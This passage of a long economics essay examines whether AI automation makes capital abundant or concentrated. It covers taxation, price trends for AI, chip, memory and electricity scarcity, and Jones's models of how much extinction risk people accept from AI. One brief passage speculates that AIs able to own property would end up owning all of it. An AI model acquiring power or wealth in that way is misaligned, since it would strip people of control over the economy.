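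Differences in saving would then compound. In the automated economy above, a family that saves 20% of its income sees its capital grow by 5% a year, and a family that saves 30% sees 10%. If they start equal, the second family is about ten times as rich after fifty years. Today someone without capital can catch up by earning a wage or founding a company, but Trammell and Patel expect machines to do the work of both employees and founders. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is combining their underused labour with imported equipment.

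### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, since people care less about the money they leave behind than about the money they will spend.

The tax has to be global because investors can shift new investment to wherever taxes are lowest. At a return of 5% a year, investors need about a decade to build up twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one. At 100% a year, they need a year or less. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of world income.

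Even a global tax would slow growth. If it lowered saving in the automated economy from 20% to 18% of output, for example, growth would fall from 5% to 4% a year, and after fifty years the economy would be 38% smaller than without the tax. Trammell and Patel accept this kind of loss. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving, but that ownership would still become concentrated.

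The economist Brian Albrecht is more worried about the decades before full automation, when people still earn wages. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that savers who need a certain return will stop saving if a tax takes part of it, so machines become scarcer and wages fall.

The *K*^0.3 economy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 70 of it, and savers require a return of 4% a year after tax and wear. If the government takes half the return, machines have to earn 8% before tax. The capital stock has to shrink by 41% for returns to rise that far, which cuts wages from 70 to about 60. The tax raises about 8, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

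That result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4%, and Albrecht acknowledges that they might behave differently. It also no longer holds at the endpoint, where there are no wages left to lose.

### Whether capital could grow forever

Albrecht also doubts that the economy would reach that endpoint. Machines might replace workers easily enough to raise capital's share to 70 or 80%, but the return on them might still eventually fall too low to justify building more. For labour's share to approach zero, either human work has to become worthless or capital has to outgrow it forever. The second requires the return on a new machine to stay above what savers demand, however many machines exist.

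Fast progress makes this harder, because existing hardware loses value when something better comes out. Albrecht suggests that AI equipment might lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want 3% for waiting, machines must earn at least 33% a year forever. The automated economy with *A* at 0.5 meets that requirement, but if 30% of its capital actually disappeared each year, people would have to save more than 60% of output to keep the stock growing.

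Most of that 30% is obsolescence, though, and an obsolete machine can still do as much work as before. It has lost value because the same money now buys a better one. The owner takes a loss, but each dollar saved now adds more productive capacity than it did last year. Investors therefore have good reason to demand a high return, but obsolescence is a poor reason to expect growth to stop.

Land and minerals are a more convincing limit. Suppose their owners receive 5% of income, so that output is proportional to *K*^0.95. Each doubling of capital then lowers the return by about 3.4%. With *A* starting at 0.5 and the original 20% saving and 5% wear, growth stops only after capital has grown about a millionfold. So Albrecht is right that capital can't grow forever if it needs land, but the limit could be very far away. It would be closer if it were hard to make machines that use less of some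 mineral.

### Who would own the machines

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from the premises but rejects the premises. These include the assumptions that people will keep owning most capital, that they can make sensible decisions about investments run by far more capable machines, and that courts will protect property on any scale. Mowshowitz expects that if AIs could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with all of it. If they couldn't, they would find it hard to trade.

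Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, raises a similar doubt in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd that AI could do everything people do and still be controlled by human owners under the property laws of 2025. He also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had all they wanted.

Even cheap goods cost something, and Mowshowitz notes that people with neither wages nor capital would starve unless someone gave them an income, but that a very small tax would be enough. If world output were a hundred times today's roughly $110 trillion, a 1% tax would pay each of eight billion people about $14,000 a year. On this view, it is fine for one person to own a galaxy while another has a nice apartment, unless the first can use that wealth to take power over the second.

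Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become politically easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to get them to work hard. They also think people who aren't needed for production can still have power if they can cause enough damage. Jan Kulveit, whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, expects people to lose that power as well.

In a later essay, *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for safer arrangements by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives citizens cash but no control beyond their vote. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, and "universal basic capital" gives them shares of their own. At the extreme, each citizen could have a switch that shuts down some valuable equipment, which would work a bit like a strike. Trammell and Ho also point out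 that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work employers don't value highly, so people without economic power don't always lose their income.

### Whether people spend what they save

When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, an effect economists call "rebound", and their total spending on it can rise or fall. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price falls to a tenth of what it was. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy about 3.2 times as much, and spending falls to 32% of its old level. If it is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much, and spending rises to 316% of its old level.

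*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows how rebound determines who gains from automation. In the model, people buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. They either turn the economy's *M* units of basic resources into the automated good or consume them directly. They spend a fixed β/γ units on land for every unit they consume directly, so total rent is (β/γ)(*M* − *qX*), where *q* is the price of the automated good and *X* is the quantity sold.

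Suppose *M* is 100, the proportion is 1, and people spend 20 on the automated good. Landowners then receive 80 in rent. If AI cuts the price and spending falls to 32% of 20, rent rises to about 94. If spending instead rises to 316% of 20, rent falls to about 37. AI therefore makes landowners richer only if people spend less in total on what machines produce, even though they buy more of it. Song calls the automated good abundant only when total spending on it approaches zero, which is a stricter test than a low price.

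In the model, landowners can also use more land than other people with the same purchasing power. The share of land a person uses is the average of their share of purchasing power and their share of land ownership, weighted equally in this example. Someone with average purchasing power who owns no land therefore uses half the average amount of land, however cheap automated goods become.

Song keeps *M* constant, which is a serious restriction for a model of AI. If robots also doubled the basic resources to 200, rent would rise to about 137 even in the strong-rebound case. The model also assumes competition, so it leaves out owners who keep prices high with patents, as in Frase's rentism.

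The same reasoning applies to human work, which is also in limited supply. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell called the effect of full automation on capital's overall share ambiguous, because people might get all the machine-made goods they want so quickly that they would spend most of their money on services they want from a human. The 2025 essay had taken a firmer position, assuming that people would keep accepting machine-made alternatives.

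Trammell still expects capital's share to rise, because inventors keep creating new things to buy. A Mongolian in the distant past, not foreseeing these new goods, might have predicted that once yogurt, yurts and horses were plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. But in a counterexample from the interview, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. AI may reverse that decline if it keeps finding valuable new uses for chips.

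### When computing power keeps earning rent

The difficulty of making chips doesn't guarantee their owners a lasting income. Song compares two cases. In the first, customers want a fixed number of answers, and better software lets producers supply them with fewer resources. Chip owners receive a constant share of what producers spend, and that spending shrinks towards nothing. In a simulation, the chip owners' income falls from 64 to almost zero even though the number of chips never changes.

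In the second case, customers want more answers than the chips can supply, so the price stays above the cost of running the chips. The chips' owners collect the difference, and their income in the simulation rises from about 446 to 607 as AI improves.

The premium Anthropic paid for short-notice compute in 2026 fits the second case. The rent will last only if demand keeps growing at least as fast as builders can add capacity.

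### Land, materials, heat and time

Robots could build taller towers and artificial islands, but they couldn't put more sites beside the same park. Minerals are less of a constraint for now, because cheap energy makes recycling easier and poorer ores worth mining. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to keep a small share of income for a long time. But they presume the share would rise to 100% if robots filled the world with factories and solar panels. In that distant economy, all income would go to the owners of land and minerals, and owning machines would earn nothing.

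Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundred times as much would add about 4 watts per square metre, which is roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use grew 5% a year, it would reach that level in 94 years. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than fusion or fission would, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. More efficient machines and moving industry into space would also help.

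Time doesn't become more plentiful. People need time to enjoy what they buy, such as a concert, and they have only 24 hours a day however rich they are.

A two-hour concert takes two hours of the musicians' time as well as the audience's. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that such services become more expensive relative to goods that machines help produce. Suppose a chair and a haircut each take an hour of work, and machines then cut the chair to six minutes. A haircut now costs as much as ten chairs. If people keep buying equal numbers of each, haircuts rise from 50% to 91% of their spending on the two. An hour's work still pays for a haircut, so haircuts are no less affordable than before. But as long as some important services need people, this effect can keep labour's share of income high, or even raise it.

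### Work that people want from people

Full automation would remove the practical need for a human barber, so Baumol's effect would depend on whether customers still prefer one. Thompson thinks they would. He notes that 81% of American workers farmed in 1810 and only about 1% did two centuries later, and that new kinds of work nobody could have foreseen replaced the old. He expects people to value art, companionship and even podcasts because they come from another person.

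Some experimental evidence supports this. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel about a study in which people spent real money on an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a human artist's print much more highly than an AI's. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human artist's print, but about the same for the AI's. So people may pay for a connection with a particular artist, which is hard to sell on a large scale. Imas says economists don't have the data to tell how many jobs work like this.

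Patel objects that money would leak out of the human economy. People spend some of their income on machine-made goods, and machines building factories for other machines create no demand for services such as a human barista's. If owners reinvest a fifth of output and spend a tenth of the rest on human services, workers receive 8% of output. That could still mean high wages if output were enormous, but it is far below the 60% or so that labour receives now.

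### Trust and status

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the scarcest input will be people who can check what machines have done. Computing power keeps making it cheaper to have AI do a task, but checking the result takes human experience and sometimes a long wait. A reader can judge a chatbot's short answer in seconds, but a company may need years to find out whether an AI's business strategy was sound.

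They divide the future economy into three sectors. The Solvable Economy covers tasks with measurable results, such as driving, where AI pushes the cost towards zero. In the Verified Economy, mistakes are expensive, so doctors and engineers are paid to check the AI's work and take responsibility for it. In the Status Games Economy, people pay for rarity, origin or human attention, as with a hand-knitted scarf.

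The argument about the first sector depends on the claim that physical limits are gaps in knowledge, so enough computing could make energy and matter effectively abundant. More knowledge would help people find better ores and design more efficient machines, but used energy would still turn into heat.

The Verified Economy seems more plausible, but it depends on somebody making firms pay for their mistakes. Suppose an AI drafts a contract for $1 and a lawyer charges $200 to check it. A firm that expects unchecked errors to cost it $100 per contract will skip the lawyer. If its customers can sue and the expected cost rises to $500, the firm will hire the lawyer.

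Human checkers might not keep this income for long. Their corrections become training data that helps AI take over the checking, and some work, such as mathematical proofs, is already easy to verify. Guaranteeing against large losses also requires a lot of money. Catalini and colleagues expect a few firms with big balance sheets to dominate that business, which means much of the reward for trust could go to capital as well.

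No amount of production can make status plentiful. The economist Fred Hirsch called things like status positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better.

If everyone's income rises tenfold, the price of a hundred houses on the world's best beach can rise tenfold too, and the same hundred families will live in them. But if capital owners' incomes rise a hundredfold and everyone else's only tenfold, the owners will outbid anyone who lives on a wage. The losing bidders might still have all the food, medicine and robots they could use. Trammell and Patel use the same example, with quadrillionaires bidding for the most beautiful beach.

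## What prices and investment show so far

Keynes expected the return on capital to fade as machines became plentiful, while Trammell and Patel expect it to stay high. Both describe an economy far more automated than today's, but AI services already provide some early evidence about one automated good and the owners of the capital that produces it. These services have become much cheaper, and companies have spent heavily on the chips, buildings and power they require.

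### The price of machine intelligence

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by Epoch AI that shows the fastest price falls. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since 2021.

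Roodman and Bye's main example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. The average fall of 13-fold a year is much slower, at about 47-fold over 18 months. The decline in costs slows from 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score to about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first lab to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it.

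Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much smaller decline. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a scale of ability built from benchmark scores and found that, for models of equal ability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The two estimates measure different things. Suppose that in January the only model scoring 75 costs $10 to use. By December a small new model also scores 75 and costs $1, while the best model scores 90 and costs $10. The lowest price for a score of 75 has fallen by 90%, but a customer who always buys the best model still pays $10 and gets a better product. Epoch AI's method records the 90% fall. Zhu's method uses prices across the whole range of models, so the cheapest option has less influence. Zhu also measures the price per token, which misses the savings when a model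 needs fewer tokens to answer a question.

| What is compared | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | three years to 2026 | −92% |
| List price per token at equal ability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| List price of the same model over time (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | −7% |
| Average list price of the tested models on sale (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | +7% |

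The last two rows show how AI gets cheaper. Labs mostly keep an existing model's price the same and release a better model at a similar price. Zhu's index therefore moves in steps, and two months of 2025 account for half of its total fall. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, though the uncertainty interval is wide enough to allow for a modest decline.

Neither estimate gives the cost of getting a piece of work done. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but had to rely on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, and covered few of the cheapest models, so the result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running frontier models was rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models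 tried on the organisation's own work tasks met the standard it expects of an employee. If someone has to check and correct the output, the cost of the work also includes that person's wages, which haven't fallen as model prices have.

Another doubt is whether investors are subsidising customers. Nils Lehr suggested in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that the curve would be much flatter if it included the labs' losses. For Anthropic, at least, the effect looks small. Its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of its revenue, so slightly higher prices would have covered it if customers had kept buying as much. Other labs may be losing more, but a subsidy would have to grow enormously every year to explain a 13-fold annual fall.

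### Chips, and the demand for them

The supply of computing power is growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates from companies' financial reports and disclosures that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, using an index that also counts memory and the links between chips.

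Demand seems to be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process was growing about tenfold a year. If the chips could serve ten times the demand at the start, customers would use up the spare capacity in a little over two years at those rates, or in about three years if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year.

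This comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models that produce those tokens are, and a small model needs far less computing power per token. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones. Prices could therefore rise for frontier models and fall sharply for last year's abilities. The premium Anthropic paid for short-notice compute in the third quarter suggests that chips, at least, were already scarce.

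### Electricity

AI still uses little of the world's energy. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January estimate that all the AI chips sold by then would need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is around 0.05% of the 20 trillion watts the world consumes across all forms of energy. But the demand is concentrated, and the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, close to the output of a nuclear reactor.

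Data centres are straining some local electricity markets. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting June 2024 to $329 for the year starting June 2026, the most the auction rules allowed. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of the auction for the year starting June 2025 to existing and expected data centres. Bloomberg found in September 2025 that wholesale power near data centres cost up to 267% more than five years earlier, although higher gas prices also contributed.

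Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices, which affect household bills, probably because more customers shared the fixed cost of the network. This effect can reverse once a region has to build new plants and lines, which may be happening in PJM.

The costs of generating power have moved in different directions:

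- **Solar:** The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of power from new large solar farms at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% below 2010 but no lower than the year before.
- **Storage:** BloombergNEF's survey found that battery packs for grid storage cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 45% less than in 2024.
- **Gas:** The investment bank Lazard estimated in June 2025 that power from a new American gas plant cost 5 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, the most in a decade. Turbines were scarce, partly because of data centres.
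- **Nuclear:** Lazard's range for new reactors was 14 to 22 cents, hardly different from a year earlier.

There is no good evidence that AI has lowered any of these costs yet. Most of the fall in solar costs came before 2022, from larger factories and better manufacturing, and battery costs were falling in a similar way long before ChatGPT was released. For gas, AI has probably raised the cost.

Data-centre owners can tolerate expensive electricity because it is a small part of their costs. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $530 million on power. On the earlier figures, it has to bring in $7.1 billion a year to give its investors a 10% return, so electricity accounts for about 7% of the cost of its computing. If the finished building stood idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, investors would forgo $3.8 billion, so it makes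 sense for owners to outbid other users for power they can have immediately.

### Memory, phones and computers

The clearest case of AI making something else scarcer is memory chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, as the bottleneck on AI chip production. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this memory made up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. The same manufacturers make memory for phones and laptops, and AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of all capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Faisal (2026), *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*.

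IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% and then 12.6%, to 953 million, and PC shipments to fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. Part of the smartphone decline has already happened. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the steepest quarterly fall on record. The annual forecast is less certain. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall for the year.

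These forecasts imply that people will buy a quarter fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025 and spend about 13% more on them in total. The rise in the average price overstates how much any given phone will go up, because cheap phones are making up a smaller share of sales. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. For someone who can only afford a phone in that range, that may be worse than a price rise. The phones on which many poorer people would use AI are becoming harder to buy even as AI itself gets cheaper.

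Memory makers are earning a scarcity rent. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of memory to AI chip companies, lost money in 2023 but had an operating margin of 58% in the last quarter of 2025. The industry has a long history of booms that end when new factories open, and IDC expects the current shortage to last until at least late 2028. If margins collapse then, the industry will have followed the path Keynes described, while steady margins would mean that demand had kept up with the new factories.

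### Who pays for the data centres

Companies now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI chips and data centres. In February 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet planned $175 billion to $185 billion, roughly double its 2025 total. Some of this spending is for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI notes that this was almost 40% of all growth, and more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. The estimate counts money spent on building and doesn't measure how useful the finished data centres will be.

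Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for this out of what they earned, but Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that they have to draw on savings, borrow, or get someone else to own the buildings. Meta turned to outside owners in October 2025, when funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana. Labs without a profitable older business depend on outside money even more, as Anthropic's share sale showed.

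So the AI industry is drawing in more of other people's savings as its product gets cheaper. Savers seem willing to invest, and Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to limit computing power in the near future. Capital is therefore available, but it isn't plentiful in Keynes's sense, because savers still expect a return.

### Interest rates and income shares

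If capital were becoming less scarce, we would expect interest rates to fall gradually. Ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded about 4% in 2000 and about −1% in 2021, a decline that resembled the future Keynes described. By 2025 they yielded around 2%. AI is a poor explanation for most of that rise, which came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and ChatGPT was barely out. Government borrowing has probably kept rates up since then, and the data-centre boom may have contributed.

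Rates also depend on what people expect. Someone who expects AI to make them rich in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects AI to kill them. Either belief would push long-term rates up if enough investors held it. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for this effect in bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell, on average, and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, including both a post-scarcity economy and extinction, were less likely than before. The result is odd and based on a small number of releases, but it does not support the idea that bond investors are preparing for abundance.

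Income shares fit Trammell and Patel's forecast somewhat better. In the third quarter of 2025, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.8% of what those businesses produced, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began keeping records in 1947. Before 2000 the figure was usually above 60%. But most of the fall happened before generative AI existed, and economists have attributed it to causes including trade and the power of large companies. Part of the remaining income also pays to replace worn-out equipment rather than becoming profit, and that part grows when companies buy chips that are out of date within a few years.

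### Why both accounts fit

The unit cost of machine intelligence has collapsed while demand for chips, memory, power and investors' money has risen. Trammell and Patel's account predicts this pattern for the long run, because there continues to be useful work for extra machines. Keynes's account predicts it only for a transition, until people have built enough of the cheaper machines. The evidence so far fits both accounts, though it counts against the expectation that cheap AI would immediately reduce the need for investment.

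Prices and investment could look exactly the same for years whether or not people's wants have a limit. Suppose people will eventually want a thousand times as much computing as they use now, and no more. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, it will take about seven and a half years to reach that limit.

A sudden fall in returns wouldn't prove that capital is becoming less scarce either. Telecom companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt when customers didn't arrive in time. Fibre owners lost their income, but other capital kept earning a return, and later businesses used the cables. If the labs' revenue disappoints, data centre owners could lose their income in 2027 or 2028 while capital in general remains as scarce as before.

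### What would tell them apart

Total spending on automated goods would be more informative than their prices, and it is easier to measure because it doesn't need the quality adjustments that Zhu and Epoch AI disagree about. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about as fast as the cost of a given benchmark score was falling. This is a strong rebound, and AI is nowhere near abundant by Song's test, under which a good is abundant only if spending on it approaches zero. But Anthropic took some of that revenue from rivals, and much of it came from customers who had no use for the weaker models of 2025. A better measure would cover everything that AI produces or helps to produce, such as software and translation, and track its share of people's spending over decades.

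If that share shrinks, rents on fixed assets would show where the income goes. It is useful to compare assets that builders can copy, such as memory factories, with those they can't, such as land in city centres. If memory margins fall after 2028 while land takes a growing share of income, scarcity will have moved from memory to land. If both shrink relative to income, the case for abundance gets much stronger. We can't tell which will happen from today's high rents on chips, because they may only reflect how long a factory takes to build.

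The most direct test is the net return on new capital, which is what an extra machine earns after subtracting its loss of value. Published profits don't reliably measure this. Several large technology companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years. A company that has just bought $400 billion of equipment and spreads the cost over six years records $67 billion of it in the first year. If the equipment loses 30% of its value that year, as Albrecht suggests AI hardware might, the true cost is $120 billion and the company's profit is $53 billion lower than reported. Average profits can also mislead, because chips bought before a shortage may earn far more than those bought during it.

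Economists would then need to track that return as machines multiply. In the *K*^0.3 economy, a hundredfold increase in capital cuts the hire charge on each machine by 96%, while in the fully automated economy the charge stays the same. At the current pace, the computing power of the world's AI chips could grow a hundredfold in about five years, so economists will be able to test this on chips long before they can test it on the economy's capital as a whole. But Keynes's prediction requires the return to fade on every kind of capital, and a glut of chips could easily coincide with a shortage of the robots or power plants that people build next.

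## Whether abundance would make AI development safer

Economists may need decades to learn whether capital is becoming less scarce. Why people want capital also matters for AI safety. If labs cut corners because they need money, they might take more care in a world where money mattered less.

### What labs race for

Abundance would most clearly weaken the desire for a higher income. An engineer who has a good house, excellent medical care and a robot to do the chores has less reason to rush out a model for a bonus. But the people who run the labs are already rich. Cheaper goods would hardly change how they live, so they probably work on frontier AI for some other reason.

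A commercial lab also needs revenue to pay for its next chips, and very cheap computing would ease that pressure. But it wouldn't remove the commercial reward for winning if patents or secrecy let the leader keep charging for its models, as in the scenario Frase calls rentism. If Trammell and Patel are right that nearly all income will go to the owners of machines, that reward could grow even as goods became cheaper.

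Power and status are even harder to make plentiful. Whoever controls the most capable AI might be able to sway elections or direct armies, even if everyone else lives well, and only one team can be the first to build it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects legitimacy and positional goods to remain scarce even after AI can do most mental work. People who had everything else might compete harder for those scarce goods.

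Governments race mainly for security. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 without private investors. Abundance could remove some causes of conflict, such as competition for oil. But a government that fears a rival's AI would have much the same reason to fear it if both countries were rich, and it would have more money to spend on the race.

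In the earlier example of three racing labs, whether abundance stops the race depends on how much of the prize is income. Each lab gained 4 by speeding up, a tenth of a prize worth 40, and lost 3 to the added danger, so the race stops if the prize falls below 30. If income makes up 15 of the 40, abundance that made income worthless would cut the prize to 25 and stop the race. If income makes up only 5, the prize would fall to 35 and the race would continue. Nobody has measured how much of the prize is income for real labs.

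### How wealth changes the risks people accept

Abundance might also make people more careful by giving them more to lose. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the growth that AI could bring with the chance that it kills everyone. It starts from standard American estimates, which value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption.

How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that converts consumption into wellbeing. Suppose *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and death counts as zero. With the formula 6 + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to wellbeing, without limit. With the formula 7 − 1/*c*, wellbeing can never exceed 7. Under both formulas, a person with today's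 average consumption scores 6, and a year of that person's life is worth six times their yearly consumption.

Suppose AI will either kill everyone or multiply consumption by ten. With the logarithmic formula, the tenfold increase would raise an average person's wellbeing from 6 to 8.30. A risk of death *p* is worth taking if (1 − *p*) × 8.30 exceeds 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 27.7%. With the bounded formula, wellbeing would rise only to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk is 13.0%. The table repeats the calculation for people who start out poorer or richer.

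| Highest acceptable risk of death for ten times the consumption | Starting at half today's average | Starting at today's average | Starting at ten times today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic formula, 6 + ln *c* | 30.3% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Bounded formula, 7 − 1/*c* | 26.5% | 13.0% | 1.3% |

Wealth can therefore make people more cautious, but how much depends on the formula. Jones finds the logarithmic formula unappealing because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. The bounded formula is also flawed, because it treats life as worse than death when consumption is below a seventh of today's average. Either way, poor and rich people could agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to build it.

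In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With the logarithmic formula, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. With the bounded formula, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't start under either formula.

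Jones also considers a single gamble taken at the start. With the bounded formula, people should accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and at most a 7.1% risk to get infinite consumption immediately. These limits are below the 13% in the table partly because people in this model would get richer even without AI.

If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29.0%, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. A much longer life is one of the few things very rich people can't already buy, which may be why some of them still want AI quickly.

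In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In the main case, where the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. None of these figures includes the value of protecting future generations.

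Under the same equations, if income were ten times as high, the best amount to spend on safety research would be about 9% of income instead of 16%, which is still more than five times as much money. That would remove nearly all of the risk that money can remove, compared with two thirds in the main case. This assumes that safety research doesn't become more expensive as people get richer.

It also describes what society should spend, whereas a lab counts only the part of the danger that it bears itself. Richer owners would do more to protect their own lives but could still ignore most of the danger to everyone else. Jones calls the labs' externalities "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

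### Abundance arrives after the danger

Labs have to build powerful AI before it can make everyone rich, so they take the largest risks while people still have today's incomes. With the bounded formula, an average person would accept a 13% risk for the first tenfold rise in consumption, and would lower that limit to 1.3% only after becoming richer.

The gap could be long. In Gan's racing scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three months. If there were a million robots at the start and their number doubled every year, there would be fewer than three million when the takeoff ended, and Altman's billion robots would be more than eight years away.

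Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect danger from AI before abundance. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones that machines can't do hold back the rest, so growth speeds up greatly only after AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. But someone who wants to cause harm may need to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab long before AI can run a whole economy.

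The promise of abundance makes winning more attractive. If the three labs come to believe the winner will own a large part of a far richer economy, and the prize rises from 40 to 80, each lab gains 8 by speeding up. It will do so even if that adds almost 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Delay also looks worse, because everyone waits longer for the benefits.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that we may live in a "time of perils", in which people can build very dangerous technology but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on protection. If so, it might be safest to grow faster and leave this period sooner. Suppose the period lasts 20 years with a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 18%. Getting through it in ten years would cut the total to about 10% if the yearly risk stayed the same, but the total would still be about 18% if going twice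 as fast doubled the yearly risk.

In the main version of Gan's model, though, labs are safer on balance when they go slower than they would in a race. So anyone arguing for speed has to show that growth would improve protection faster than it adds danger. That seems doubtful for AI as long as the chips that would produce the growth also train stronger models.

### The case against delay

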